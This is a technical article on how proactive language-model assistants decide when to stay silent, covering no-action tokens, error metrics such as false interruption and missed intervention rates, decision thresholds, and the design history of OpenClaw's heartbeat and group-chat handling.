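# Language models as gatekeepers: policies that speak only when needed, and how they fail

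## What a silence-by-default policy is and how its errors are counted

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An ordinary chatbot replies to every message. Developers now also build assistants that run when nobody has asked anything. For example, a timer may start the model every half hour to look for problems, or the model may follow a group chat or the video from a wearable camera. These assistants should often send nothing.

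A gatekeeper policy is the instructions or training that determine whether the model sends a message each time it is called. A decision point is any occasion on which the model must make this choice. The policy is silent by default if the model sends nothing unless it finds a reason to speak. The wrapper is the ordinary program that calls the model, reads its output, and delivers or drops the message. The system can err by speaking when it should have stayed silent (over-triggering), staying silent when the recipient needed a message (over-suppression), or sending something relevant that the recipient already knows (repetition).

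### Why silence needs a token

A language model must output something every time it is called, even when it should stay out of the conversation. *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026), a dataset for teaching models when to join a group conversation, handles this with a no-action token, an agreed output that the wrapper reads as "send nothing". It uses the character ">" because it has no meaning of its own in English conversation. In *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a model watches a computer user's activity and either proposes a task or writes "null". OpenClaw, a program that links language models to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and other messaging services, uses NO_REPLY, according to its *Messages* documentation page. Any string works as long as the model and the wrapper share it and it rarely appears in ordinary messages.

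Spoken systems have the same problem in a more extreme form. *Chronological Thinking in Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Language Models* (2025) describes models that listen and talk at the same time, most of which generate a silence token repeatedly while the user is speaking. The paper argues that this wastes the listening time and biases the model's later predictions.

An empty output is an ambiguous signal because it can mean either deliberate silence or a fault. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for developers who call Claude models, warns that a response sometimes arrives with no content, typically because the model has treated its turn as finished after receiving a tool's result. The guide treats this as a fault to fix, and one common cause is a badly arranged message history. A wrapper that treated every empty response as deliberate silence would therefore hide its own bugs.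 OpenClaw distinguishes the two cases. When the user is owed an answer and the model returns nothing, the program tries to recover and, if that fails, posts a short notice that no answer came back. If the model instead returns exactly NO_REPLY, the turn ends without a notice.

### The path of one call

Suppose a colleague writes in a group chat that the nightly software build has failed. In OpenClaw, the wrapper first checks whether it has already handled this message, since messaging services sometimes redeliver messages after a reconnection. It may also hold a text message briefly to combine it with others the same sender writes in quick succession. If the model is already running, the wrapper by default adds the new message to that run. The wrapper then builds the prompt from the standing instructions, recent messages from the chat, and the new message with the sender's name. The model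 may look things up with tools before it writes its final text. The wrapper compares that text with the no-action token and either delivers or discards it.

The model makes an error in judgement when it misreads the situation. It might mistake a failed build for routine chatter and write NO_REPLY, or it might congratulate the group on a build that nobody asked about. Better instructions, more context or further training could help prevent these errors.

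Errors of wording are different because the model has chosen correctly but expressed the choice badly. OpenClaw treats the final text as a request for silence only if the whole text is NO_REPLY, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces. If the model adds a full stop, puts the token in quotation marks or wraps it in a data structure, the chat receives the token as an ordinary message. If the token stands alone on the first or last line of a longer text, OpenClaw removes that line and delivers the rest. This preserves a real answer with a stray token attached, but it also means that when a model writes "Nothing urgent here" and puts NO_REPLY on the next line, the group receives "Nothing urgent here". The rule is strict because a wrapper that searched for the token anywhere in the text would suppress a genuine alert that mentioned it.

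A message can also be lost because of how the model words its output. A bare NO_REPLY discards any text the model wrote during the turn but did not send, so if the model drafts a confirmation and then ends the turn with NO_REPLY, the user doesn't receive the confirmation.

The wrapper can also fail when the model has done everything right. Wrappers that display text while the model is still writing can show the beginning of a silence token before recognising it. To prevent this, OpenClaw has held back any partial output that begins with NO_REPLY since version 2026.1.10. A wrapper can also hide text it should show. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the program drops short replies that carry an older acknowledgement marker at either end, so a short but real alert with that marker attached would be lost. Wrappers also need to detect when a length limit has cut the model off. A fragment that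 reads NO_REPLY does not show that the model had finished, so OpenClaw does not treat it as silence.

The recipient cannot tell these faults apart, and an operator can do so only by storing the model's raw output next to the record of what the wrapper delivered. Nama and colleagues score the model's speak-or-silent token directly, without a wrapper, so their published error rates cover judgement and some of the wording but not the mistakes a wrapper would add in a deployed system.

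### Silence, refusal and abstention

Refusal and abstention look similar to silence by default from outside. In a refusal, the system declines a request because of its content. Anthropic gives refusal a separate status: a safety classifier stops the response, the developer receives a code that names the policy category, and the usual advice is to try another model. In abstention, the model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge or evidence. Nama and colleagues call this an epistemic choice and contrast it with silence in a group, which depends on the interaction. A model may have a good answer and still do better to keep quiet because someone else is about to give it or because the remark would interrupt the conversation.

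Someone who asks a direct question should see a refusal or an "I don't know", because they can then look elsewhere. If they get silence, they may wait for an answer that is not coming. A scheduled check that finds nothing, however, doesn't need to produce a message. If a wrapper treats a safety refusal as a no-action token, the refusal becomes a missed message that nobody can see, and changing the silence instructions would not fix this.

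### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

To count errors, someone must first label each decision point by whether the system should have sent a message or stayed silent. Combining this label with what the system did gives four outcomes.

| | A message was due | Silence was right |
|---|---|---|
| System speaks | useful message (true positive, TP) | over-triggering (false positive, FP) |
| System stays silent | over-suppression (false negative, FN) | correct silence (true negative, TN) |

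The usual measures are all ratios of these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| False interruption rate (FIR) | FP / (FP + TN) | share of should-be-silent points at which the system speaks |
| Missed intervention rate (MIR) | FN / (FN + TP) | share of should-speak points at which the system is silent |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of messages sent that were due |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of due messages that went out; equals 1 − MIR |
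| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all points | share of all decisions that were right |
| F1 for speaking | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| F1 for silence | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | the same, with silence as the target |
| Macro-F1 | mean of the two F1 scores | gives both decisions equal weight |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 − (FIR + MIR) / 2 | mean of the success rates on the two kinds of point |

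The names of the two error rates come from Nama and colleagues. They are the most useful pair for comparing systems because neither depends directly on how often a message is due. Single scores are more convenient but easier to misread. F1 for speaking ignores correct silences, even though the system's main job is to stay silent. Balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5 for a degenerate policy, one that always speaks or always stays silent whatever the input. Macro-F1 for such policies varies with the data and, as Umapathi (2026) points out in *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026*, can be a substantial share of the maximum.

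Researchers use "false alarm" for two different quantities. One is the share of sent messages that were unwanted, which is one minus precision. The other is the share of should-be-silent points at which the system spoke, which is the false interruption rate. Lu and colleagues report a "False-Alarm" figure of 51.85% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and a precision of 48.15%. The two add up to 100%, so their figure is the share of sent messages that were unwanted. *PROEVENT* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026), a test of whether models can keep a calendar up to date from chat messages, reports a "False Detection Rate" that divides by the time steps at which nothing was due, so it is the false interruption rate. Its abbreviation, FDR, is also the standard one in statistics for the false discovery rate, which is one minus precision.

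The two quantities can differ greatly. GPT-4o's published recall, precision and accuracy imply about 104 accepted proposals, 112 rejected ones, 2 missed needs and only 9 to 15 correct silences among the 233 test events, which puts FP / (FP + TN) at roughly 90%. The model therefore kept quiet only about 10% of the time when it should have, not about half the time, as a reader would conclude by taking the 51.85% for a false interruption rate. Part of that 90% may reflect bad content rather than bad timing, because Lu and colleagues count any rejected proposal as a false positive, including a poor suggestion made to a user who did want help.

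### When speaking is worth the interruption

None of these measures determines how many needless messages are worth one avoided miss. That depends on how much harm each error does, and the standard way to reason about it predates language models. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook mail program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

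Horvitz assigned a utility to each of the four outcomes and compared the expected utility of acting with that of not acting. Translated to messages, let p be the probability that the recipient needs one. Let F be the cost of a needless message, meaning how much worse it is than silence when there is no need. Let M be the cost of a missed one, meaning how much worse silence is than a message when there is a need. Speaking goes wrong only if there is no need, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Silence goes wrong only if there is a need, so its expected cost is pM. Speaking is the better choice when

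(1 − p)F < pM, that is, when p > F / (F + M).

Horvitz derived the threshold by setting the two expected utilities equal; the fraction in F and M is the same result in shorter notation. If the two errors are equally bad, the system should speak when need is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless message (F = 1, M = 9), the system should speak whenever the probability of need is above 0.1, even though about nine out of ten messages sent near that threshold would be unnecessary.

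Horvitz noted that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold for acting, and that a missed action does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. LookOut could also ask the user before acting, and this middle option had its own pair of thresholds. Asking is less useful for a gatekeeper policy than it was for LookOut, because a question is itself a message that interrupts the recipient.

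M also depends on timing. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) weighed the harm of interrupting someone against the harm of deferring an alert. If a system will check again in half an hour, staying silent now often only delays the alert. M is then the harm caused by that delay, which can be small for a newsletter and enormous for a fire alarm.

The rule is harder to apply to a language model than to LookOut, whose classifier produced a probability that the program could compare with a threshold. A prompted model usually returns only a message or a token. An instruction such as "stay silent if nothing needs attention" still implies a threshold, and therefore a ratio of F to M, but leaves the ratio unstated. Two people reading it could reasonably disagree about the ratio by a factor of ten.

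### A day of forty-eight checks

An assistant that checks for news every half hour, the default interval in OpenClaw, makes 48 decisions a day. Suppose that 2 of them warrant a message, that the false interruption rate is 5% and that the missed intervention rate is 20%. On average, the assistant then sends 46 × 0.05 = 2.3 needless messages a day and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 useful ones, and misses 0.4. Its precision is 1.6 / 3.9, or about 41%, so most of its messages are needless even though it stays silent in 95% of the cases that don't warrant a message.

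| Policy | Needless | Useful | Missed | Accuracy | Precision | F1 for speaking | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant above | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 94.4% | 41% | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.875 |
| Always silent | 0 | 0 | 2 | 95.8% | undefined | 0 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Always speaks | 46 | 2 | 0 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The permanently silent policy has the highest accuracy, at 96%, but it is useless. Whether the assistant is better depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. With a weight of F = 1 for a needless message and M = 9 for a missed one, the assistant's errors total 2.3 + 3.6 = 5.9 a day, against 18 for permanent silence and 46 for constant messages. If both weights are 1, the assistant's total is 2.7 against 2 for permanent silence, and the recipient would be better off switching the assistant off. The assistant does better than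 permanent silence only when a missed message counts more than about 1.4 times as much as a needless one.

Precision is low mostly because messages are rarely needed. If 24 of the 48 checks warranted a message, the same two error rates would give 19.2 useful messages and 1.2 needless ones, a precision of 94%. A benchmark in which half the checks warrant a message can therefore make a model look far more tolerable than it would be on a day when few do. At the original rate of 2 in 48, with recall unchanged, the false interruption rate would have to fall below 0.9% for four out of five messages to be useful.

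### Why repetition needs its own count

The arithmetic so far scores each decision point separately, so it misses the error of repetition. Suppose a server's disk fills up at nine in the morning and nobody clears it until five. A check every half hour finds the disk full, and each alert would be justified on its own. If the labels record only whether there is a problem worth reporting, the day's 16 alerts count as 16 true positives, with perfect precision and recall, even though the recipient got the same news 16 times.

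One can instead write labels that account for the history, so that silence is the right answer after the first alert and the other fifteen count as false positives. This is fairer to the recipient, but it groups the repeats with irrelevant messages, which need a different remedy. Raising the threshold for speaking reduces irrelevant messages but doesn't stop the repeated disk alerts, because the probability that the disk is full stays close to one at every check. To stop the repeats, the model needs a record of what it has already sent. In Umapathi's wearable assistant, the model spoke at every opportunity when it lacked the history of its own earlier decisions.

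A separate count could simply be the share of sent messages that tell the recipient nothing new. A system can also be designed to make repetition less likely. Li and colleagues have the model output only changes to the calendar, such as inserting or deleting an event, so it has nothing to write when an appointment is unchanged. Filters on incoming messages are a much weaker defence. OpenClaw's filter for redelivered messages stops one message from starting two runs, but it treats reports of the same full disk from two separate checks as new events. Even a complete log of sent messages doesn't show everything the recipient already knows, since they may have learned of the full disk from a colleague.

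## A scheduled check-in: OpenClaw's HEARTBEAT_OK

OpenClaw is an open-source agent, a language model that can use tools such as email and files on its user's behalf. It runs on the user's device. Older documents use its earlier names, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) lists as Warelay, Clawdis, Clawdbot and Moltbot. For much of its history, OpenClaw checked for news with a heartbeat, a timer that started the model every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins. The model read a short checklist file called HEARTBEAT.md and either wrote an alert or replied HEARTBEAT_OK, the no-action token for these runs.

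OpenClaw has since moved heartbeats into its general scheduler, where NO_REPLY serves the same purpose as HEARTBEAT_OK. The project's repository gives dates for many of the changes to the heartbeat's prompt and parser, the part of the wrapper that interprets the reply. Several of those changes reduced one kind of error and made another more likely.

### What the default prompt asked for

At every heartbeat, OpenClaw told the model to read HEARTBEAT.md if the file existed, follow it strictly, leave old tasks from earlier chats alone, and reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needed attention.

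The checklist limits what the model looks at. Without one, the model has to guess what its user cares about, and if it looks for something to report, it will usually find something. The word "strictly" discourages it from adding its own checks.

The ban on old tasks matters because heartbeats normally ran inside the user's main conversation, which may contain weeks of requests. Suppose a user asked for a plumber's number in March and then found one without the agent's help. The conversation still contains what looks like an unfinished task, and the model could raise it every half hour. OpenClaw says the ban is meant to keep a default installation from returning to stale conversations. According to the line-by-line dates in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2025), the ban entered the documentation on 16 January 2026. It replaced a policy of encouraging the model, through the prompt, to consider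 outstanding tasks and check on its user now and then during the day.

The ban also applies to requests the user still wants carried out. If the user says on Monday, "Tell me on Friday if the refund hasn't arrived", a model that obeys the prompt should ignore this unless someone has copied it into the checklist. The ban doesn't cover old alerts, so a model can still report the same full disk at each heartbeat.

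The final instruction sets no threshold for speaking, and a checklist can override its default of silence. One item in OpenClaw's sample file is a light check-in during the daytime if nothing else is pending. Every heartbeat on a quiet afternoon meets that condition, so a model with no record of its last check-in could greet the user twice an hour.

### How the wrapper read the reply

In the longest-lasting version of the rule, the wrapper looked for HEARTBEAT_OK at the start or end of the reply. If the token was there, the wrapper removed it and counted the remaining characters. It dropped the reply if 300 or fewer remained, and otherwise delivered the remaining text. A token in the middle had no effect, and the recipient saw it in the message.

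Here are four invented replies and what the rule does with them.

| Reply | Characters left | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|---|
| "Checked inbox and calendar, nothing urgent. HEARTBEAT_OK" | 43 | Nothing, as intended |
| "Server disk 97% full, backups will fail tonight. HEARTBEAT_OK" | 48 | Nothing, and a real alert is lost |
| A 420-character summary of routine mail, followed by HEARTBEAT_OK | 420 | The summary, which nobody needed |
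| "I would have replied HEARTBEAT_OK, but your 3 pm flight is cancelled." | Not counted | The whole sentence, including the token |

The all-clear and the disk alert differ in length by only five characters, so no sensible length limit could separate them. The allowance is based on the assumption that a short remark next to the token is padding and a long one is probably a report. This assumption is weak for phone messages, because good alerts are short. A full 160-character text message fits well within the allowance.

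The wrapper drops the disk alert only if the model disobeys OpenClaw's instruction to leave the token out of alerts. OpenClaw's documentation gives no figure for how often this happens. As an illustration, the assistant in the earlier example missed 20% of the messages that were due. If it also attached the token to one in ten of its alerts, and all of them were short, the wrapper would raise its missed intervention rate to 28% (1 − 0.8 × 0.9).

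### From an exact match to 300 characters

The first design dropped text in far fewer cases. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat polling plan (2025-11-26)* called for silence only if the whole reply, after trimming spaces, equalled the token. The wrapper would remove the token from any other reply and send the rest. Under this plan the disk alert would get through, but so would "Checked inbox and calendar, nothing urgent." The plan also treated an empty reply as silence, to avoid spurious messages.

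By 27 December the project had gone to the other extreme. The *Heartbeat (Gateway)* page of that date states that OpenClaw discards any response containing the token. This rule would have discarded all four invented replies, including the news of the cancelled flight. The code at the time applied the same rule to ordinary conversation, so a user who asked what HEARTBEAT_OK meant would have received no answer if the model's explanation included the term.

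OpenClaw's code change *fix: refine HEARTBEAT_OK handling* then introduced the check for the token at the start and end of the reply, with an allowance of 30 characters for other text. The documentation OpenClaw published on 2 January 2026 already describes this check. One of the automated tests included in the change confirms that the wrapper drops "ALERT HEARTBEAT_OK", and another confirms that it delivers 31 letters followed by the token. Dropping a very short alert is therefore expected behaviour under the tests. The one exception is a reply with an image or other media attached, which the wrapper does not drop.

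The code in that change compared exact characters, so it could miss the token. The wrapper would have delivered "All quiet. HEARTBEAT_OK." in full because that reply ends in a full stop, not the token. Some operators configure a label that appears before everything the agent sends, which could cause a similar failure at the start of the reply. OpenClaw's *fix(heartbeat): bound responsePrefix strip for ack detection* removes that label before the wrapper looks for the token.

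On 12 January the documented default allowance rose from 30 characters to 300. The dated history gives no reason. A likely one is that models kept adding a sentence or two to their all-clears, which exceeded the old limit of about five words. The change would have stopped those needless messages but made real alerts more likely to be dropped. In less than seven weeks, the same disk alert would have been delivered under the original plan, dropped in late December, delivered in early January and dropped again from 12 January.

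For a while, operators could set the limit. At 0, the wrapper dropped only replies that contained nothing but the token, which is close to the November plan. OpenClaw later fixed the limit at 300 and kept it only for older custom prompts that still use HEARTBEAT_OK.

### Putting the decision in its own field

The parser has to infer whether to send an alert from the same text that contains the alert. OpenClaw later gave the model another way to answer, a tool named `heartbeat_respond`, which puts the decision and the message in separate fields. The model sets `notify` to false to stay silent, or sets it to true and writes the alert in `notificationText`. If the model calls the tool and also writes ordinary text, the wrapper uses the tool call.

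With this format, a misplaced token cannot suppress the disk alert, and a long explanation cannot cause a message to be sent when the model meant to stay silent. The format doesn't help if the model wrongly decides the disk is unimportant. It also doesn't help if the model answers in plain text instead of calling the tool, because the wrapper then falls back on the text rule.

If the model calls the tool with notify set to false but reports something meaningful, OpenClaw keeps the result and shows it to the model when the user next writes in that conversation. For example, if a heartbeat finds that a parcel will come a day late, the model can stay quiet and mention the delay when the user writes about something else. This makes silence less risky without adding an interruption, as long as the news can wait for a conversation that may not happen until tomorrow. OpenClaw also records an alert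 that it could not deliver and the reason. But it stores only the latest outcome, so the model cannot use this record as a list of everything it has reported.

### Checks that run before the model

A heartbeat that calls the model costs money even when the answer is HEARTBEAT_OK. OpenClaw therefore used ordinary code to skip a run when any of these conditions held:

- The time was outside the active hours set by the operator.
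- The agent was busy with other work, in which case OpenClaw tried again later.
- HEARTBEAT.md existed but contained nothing beyond blank lines, headings, comments or empty checklist items.
- The file listed tasks with their own intervals and none of them was due.
- The operator had switched off alerts, acknowledgements and status indicators.

Task intervals can greatly reduce the number of model calls. A calendar scan due every two hours needs 12 calls a day, while a half-hourly heartbeat without intervals would make 48. OpenClaw marked a task as done only after the run had completed its normal reply, so a task stayed due if its run was skipped.

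These checks can keep OpenClaw silent without any assessment of the news, and the recipient can't tell a mistake in them from a quiet day. For example, an operator who wants heartbeats around the clock might set the active hours from 08:00 to 08:00. OpenClaw treats this as a zero-length window and skips every heartbeat. This produces a degenerate policy that is always silent, even though nothing is wrong with the model or its prompt. An empty checklist file also prevents the run, but if the file is missing, the model still runs and decides what to do.

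OpenClaw can run a fixed script on a schedule without calling a language model, which is enough for checks such as comparing disk usage with a limit. The model is more useful for questions that are hard to write as a rule, such as whether an email is urgent.

### Where the alert went

Even a correct alert that gets past the parser has to go to the right place. In mid-January 2026, OpenClaw sent heartbeat messages by default to the last contact the agent had used. That contact could be a group, so other people might have seen a private reminder. On 25 February, the documented default changed to "none". With that setting, the heartbeat still ran, but OpenClaw sent no heartbeat messages to outside messaging services.

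This setting was the safest for privacy but the worst for alerts. A user who installed OpenClaw, wrote a careful checklist and never chose a destination would have received no heartbeat messages on their phone. Even if the model judged every case correctly, the missed intervention rate for the user would be 100%, and they would still pay for the model calls. The setting makes sense for someone who only wants the agent to update its internal notes.

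A later version changed the default again. OpenClaw now looked for the agent's owner in its list of permitted contacts and sent alerts to that person's direct messages, never to a group. If it found no owner, it skipped the run before calling the model. The first alert sent this way included a note that the agent was making periodic checks and instructions for keeping them internal.

A user who receives nothing also cannot tell whether the heartbeat found nothing to report or stopped working. OpenClaw could forward each HEARTBEAT_OK to show that the heartbeat is running, but at the default interval this would mean up to 48 messages a day, which staying silent is meant to avoid. A status indicator in the interface is less intrusive. The scheduler described in OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes goes further by recording separately whether a job ran and whether its result arrived. By default,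 it sends a warning after two failures in a row if an alert route exists. A recurring job turns off after ten failures in a row, with instructions for turning it back on.

The same release created a new way to lose alerts. OpenClaw stopped reading HEARTBEAT.md while running, and existing users have to run a repair command to move the file's contents into the scheduler's database. Someone who upgraded without running it could keep editing a checklist that no longer had any effect.

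### What the model remembers between checks

Whether a heartbeat repeats an earlier alert depends largely on how much of the earlier exchange the model can read. By default, heartbeats ran in the main conversation, so the model could read its nine o'clock alert about the disk and the user's reply, "I'll fix it after lunch". From March 2026, operators could instead run each heartbeat in a fresh session. The model then started without any conversation history and might have no record that it had already mentioned the disk.

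OpenClaw estimates that using a fresh session cuts a run from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. At 48 runs a day, the total falls from 4.8 million tokens to roughly 100,000 to 240,000. The saving depends on how long the existing conversation is, and the price may fall by a smaller proportion than the token count, because many providers store text the model has recently processed and charge less to reuse it. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the guide to a similar feature in the Hermes agent, notes that a heartbeat in the same conversation can reuse this stored text. Hermes offers the two arrangements as separate features. Its heartbeat runs in the existing conversation, and its scheduled jobs run in fresh sessions.

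Operators could also save money by running heartbeats on a smaller model, but this worked badly with a long shared conversation. OpenClaw warns that the main conversation could stay on the smaller model after the heartbeat finished. If that model could read only 32,000 tokens at a time, the user's next message might fail because the conversation history would be too long.

The full history may also bias the decision. A language model tends to continue patterns in its context, and a day of quiet heartbeats can leave dozens of identical exchanges in which a check led to HEARTBEAT_OK. This makes another HEARTBEAT_OK more likely even if something has changed. The OpenClaw release notes list a fix that keeps reasoning from silent heartbeats out of the model's later context. It's unclear from the entry whether the aim was to prevent this kind of copying or just to save tokens. Removing silent heartbeats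 entirely could have a side effect, because a history with only alerts makes it look as though every past check led to a message.

Fresh sessions had a different problem. *Isolated Sessions, Model Quotas, and Auditability* (2026), a diagnostic note, describes heartbeat messages that arrived on Telegram but did not appear in the main conversation's transcript. If the user answered such a message with "yes, do that", the model in the main conversation might be unable to identify what "that" referred to. It also had no record that the user had already received the news. This is one OpenClaw user's account, but version 2026.8.1 fixes what seems to be the same gap by making delivered alerts visible in the conversation that received them. The release notes do not give a rate for either problem, so they don't show which arrangement produces more repeated or missed alerts.

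A short written record avoids part of the trade-off. In later versions the checklist became a private note called scratch, which OpenClaw adds to the prompt even in a fresh session. The model can rewrite the note during a heartbeat, for example to add "disk alert sent 09:00, user will fix after lunch". A few dozen tokens then give the model information it would otherwise need the whole conversation to get. However, this works only if the model writes the entry, and each rewrite replaces the entire note, so a careless one could delete the instructions along with an outdated alert.

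The move to the general scheduler made such a record more important. Heartbeats filtered out duplicate messages, but OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* warns that the new jobs do not, so users can receive repeated updates. Its sample instruction tells the model to report only changes that need attention and otherwise to reply NO_REPLY. This works only if the model has access to the state of things at the last check.

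## Group chats: from a NO_REPLY token to an explicit send command

With a heartbeat, the model decides whether to speak 48 times a day. In a busy group chat, it can easily face 200 such decisions, one for each message, and it should almost always stay silent because people are talking to each other.

The simplest way to keep an assistant quiet is to call the model only when someone mentions the assistant. This is the default in OpenClaw, according to *Groups*, its guide to group chats. OpenClaw keeps the other messages as background for the next time someone addresses the assistant. The mention rule prevents most over-triggering, but it also means the assistant can't point out, for example, that the group has the wrong departure time unless someone asks. An operator who wants that kind of help has to turn the rule off, and the model then needs a way to decline to reply.

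At first, OpenClaw had the model answer NO_REPLY to most of the messages it saw. The wrapper posted whatever the model wrote unless it detected that token. If 4 of the day's 200 messages needed an answer, the model had to produce the token correctly 196 times, and the wrapper had to detect it each time.

### Announcing the silence

In May 2026, a coding agent connected to Slack through a program called openab received a message meant for someone else. It correctly concluded in its private reasoning that it should stay silent. It then posted a message explaining that it was staying silent, even though its instructions had specifically told it not to.

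The developer who reported the problem blamed the form of the instruction, arguing that a rule against writing "I'm staying silent because..." triggers the model's habit of explaining what it is doing. The developer proposed telling the model to output only an exact silence tag, which the wrapper would discard, because models follow "output exactly this" far more reliably than "do not write that", in the developer's view.

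The argument is plausible, since a model has to output something and the prohibition doesn't specify what. But it is a developer's diagnosis rather than an experiment, with no count of announced silences under either instruction. The fix also changes both the wording of the instruction and the agent's ability to stay silent. At the time, openab posted a placeholder whenever the model returned nothing, so the agent had no working way to say nothing. Giving it one might have helped, however the instruction was worded. A better test would let the model use the tag in both conditions and vary only the wording.

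The same agents also sometimes stayed silent when a message named them along with other bots, because they noticed the other names and applied the rule about staying silent. A silence tag could not fix this error and would make it harder to notice, because the wrapper discards the tag and the person who asked sees nothing. If the agent announces its silence, that person can at least see the mistake and repeat the question.

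### Tokens that leak while the model is writing

Even when the model writes the token correctly, users can see it if one delivery route skips the filter. In February 2026, OpenClaw's web chat showed NO_REPLY to users while Telegram and Discord hid it. Robby (2026), in *fix(webchat): filter NO_REPLY token from streaming and final replies*, traced this to the code that displays text as the model writes it, which bypassed the check the other services used. The fix added the check to both the partial text and the final message.

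A filter that checks partial text only for the complete NO_REPLY will let through "NO", "NO_" and "NO_RE". It can't just delete these fragments, because "No" may be the entire answer to a question. OpenClaw's code change *Gateway* therefore stores a possible fragment without displaying it. If the reply ends at "No", the wrapper can still deliver it as the final message.

The Hermes agent similarly holds back any text that could still turn into one of its silence markers. This briefly delays answers that begin with the same letters as a marker.

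Telegram had a related problem with previews, which OpenClaw sends through a separate route from the final reply. CoClaw (2026), a help site for OpenClaw users, describes replies that appear briefly before the wrapper suppresses them. The final decision is correct, but people in the chat have already seen the text.

### When the model returns nothing

Instead of using a token, a developer could tell the model to write nothing. But crashes, timeouts and failed tool calls can also leave a reply empty. To make these faults visible, openab posted "(no response)" in place of any empty reply, which made an agent that had correctly stayed silent look broken.

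The placeholder didn't help much with real faults either. On 17 May, two openab agents that were supposed to review a code change both returned it. The program hadn't logged the errors, so nobody could tell whether a tool had failed, the agents had run out of time or something else had happened. The developer proposed adding a setting to turn off the placeholder and logging the errors behind it.

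PicoClaw, another open-source agent program, had the same conflict. Its wrapper responds to an empty output with a message that begins "The model returned an empty response". ufobat (2026), in *Feat/silent processing*, proposed an optional mode for agents that follow a group and take notes without joining in. In a test on a Raspberry Pi with a Qwen model and a Telegram group, the agent updated its memory file after each message and posted nothing when the model wrote no text. The mode also hides the notice that an agent has reached its limit on tool calls. ufobat hid it to keep internal diagnostics out of the group, but an agent that hits the limit halfway through its work then posts nothing, just like one that finished.

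According to the version of OpenClaw's *Groups* that came with release 2026.6.9, an empty output is equivalent to NO_REPLY in groups that allow silence. Under the current rules, OpenClaw still lets an empty reply pass quietly if nobody was owed an answer, but records it as empty rather than as a deliberate NO_REPLY. People in the group see no difference, but the operator can now notice if a model that normally writes the token suddenly starts returning nothing.

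Empty replies are also awkward to test. In *Unable to Validate Empty Responses*, a post on the support forum of the voice-agent company Vapi, a developer describes telling an assistant to stay silent by returning an empty string. Vapi's test runner treated the missing output as an error and never reached the evaluation step, so a correct silence could not pass. An explicit phrase avoids this problem. Retell AI's *Make the agent stay silent* describes one for phone calls, NO_RESPONSE_NEEDED, which the caller never hears.

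### How strictly to match the token

Hermes, like OpenClaw, compares the whole reply with the token, but it accepts more variants. It recognises NO_REPLY, "NO REPLY", SILENT and [SILENT], ignores case, and removes most stray punctuation from the ends before comparing. The table applies both rules to invented replies.

| Model's reply | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| NO_REPLY followed by a full stop | Posts the token | Stays silent |
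| "No reply." (answering "Has the landlord written back?") | Posts the answer | Stays silent, and the answer is lost |
| "The bot writes NO_REPLY when it has nothing to add." | Posts the sentence | Posts the sentence |
| "Nothing for me here. NO_REPLY" on one line | Posts the whole line | Posts the whole line |
| "I'm staying silent because this is for Ana." | Posts the sentence | Posts the sentence |

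Hermes's looser rule keeps the token out of the chat when the model adds a full stop, but it also blocks a few ordinary answers, such as "Silent." in reply to a question about how to pronounce the "b" in "debt". These collisions should be rare, and an operator could prevent most of them by accepting only strings that nobody would write in conversation. Hermes also removes asterisks and quotation marks but not backticks, which models often put around code, so a NO_REPLY between backticks would still appear in the chat.

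Hermes accepts a marker only if the run succeeded, so that a failed run whose text happens to match isn't mistaken for a deliberate silence.

PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, also delivers prose that merely mentions NO_REPLY. The operator can replace the standard markers with a single custom token, which the reply must match exactly. However, silence markers have no effect unless the operator turns on the `allow_silence` setting. An operator who tells the model in the prompt to use NO_REPLY but forgets the setting will presumably find NO_REPLY posted in the group.

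For a time, after the code change *fix(auto-reply): land #31080 from @scoootscooob*, OpenClaw removed a NO_REPLY at the end of a sentence and delivered the rest. The fourth reply in the table would have become "Nothing for me here." Users would not have seen the token, but they would still have received a pointless message. OpenClaw now removes the token only when it is on its own line.

None of these rules catches the last reply, because the model wrote that it was staying silent instead of outputting the token. A wrapper could search for phrases such as "staying silent", but it would also suppress a real message about a fire alarm that was staying silent.

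Changing the token can also break instructions that used to work. ClawHub's *Group Chats*, a set of instructions that OpenClaw users can install, sensibly tells the agent to answer direct questions, correct important misinformation, and stay out of casual banter. But it signals silence with HEARTBEAT_OK, the older token from scheduled checks. OpenClaw now strips that token without treating it as a request for silence. If the run required a reply, the group can get a missing-answer notice after a joke that needed no response.

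### Posting only through a tool

OpenClaw's later design for busy groups, described in *Ambient room events*, reverses the default from posting to silence. A message that doesn't mention the assistant becomes a "room event", which the model reads as background. The model's final text then stays private, and to post in the room, the model has to call the message tool with the action "send". Mentions, commands and direct messages still count as ordinary requests.

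If two colleagues are joking about a slow printer, the model might write "They're just joking, so I'll stay out of this". Under the token design, that sentence would appear in the chat. In an ambient room nobody sees it, and the model needs no special string to stay silent. It can also update its notes without posting anything. Wording mistakes therefore no longer cause unwanted messages, but the model can still misjudge the conversation and use the tool to post a remark nobody needed.

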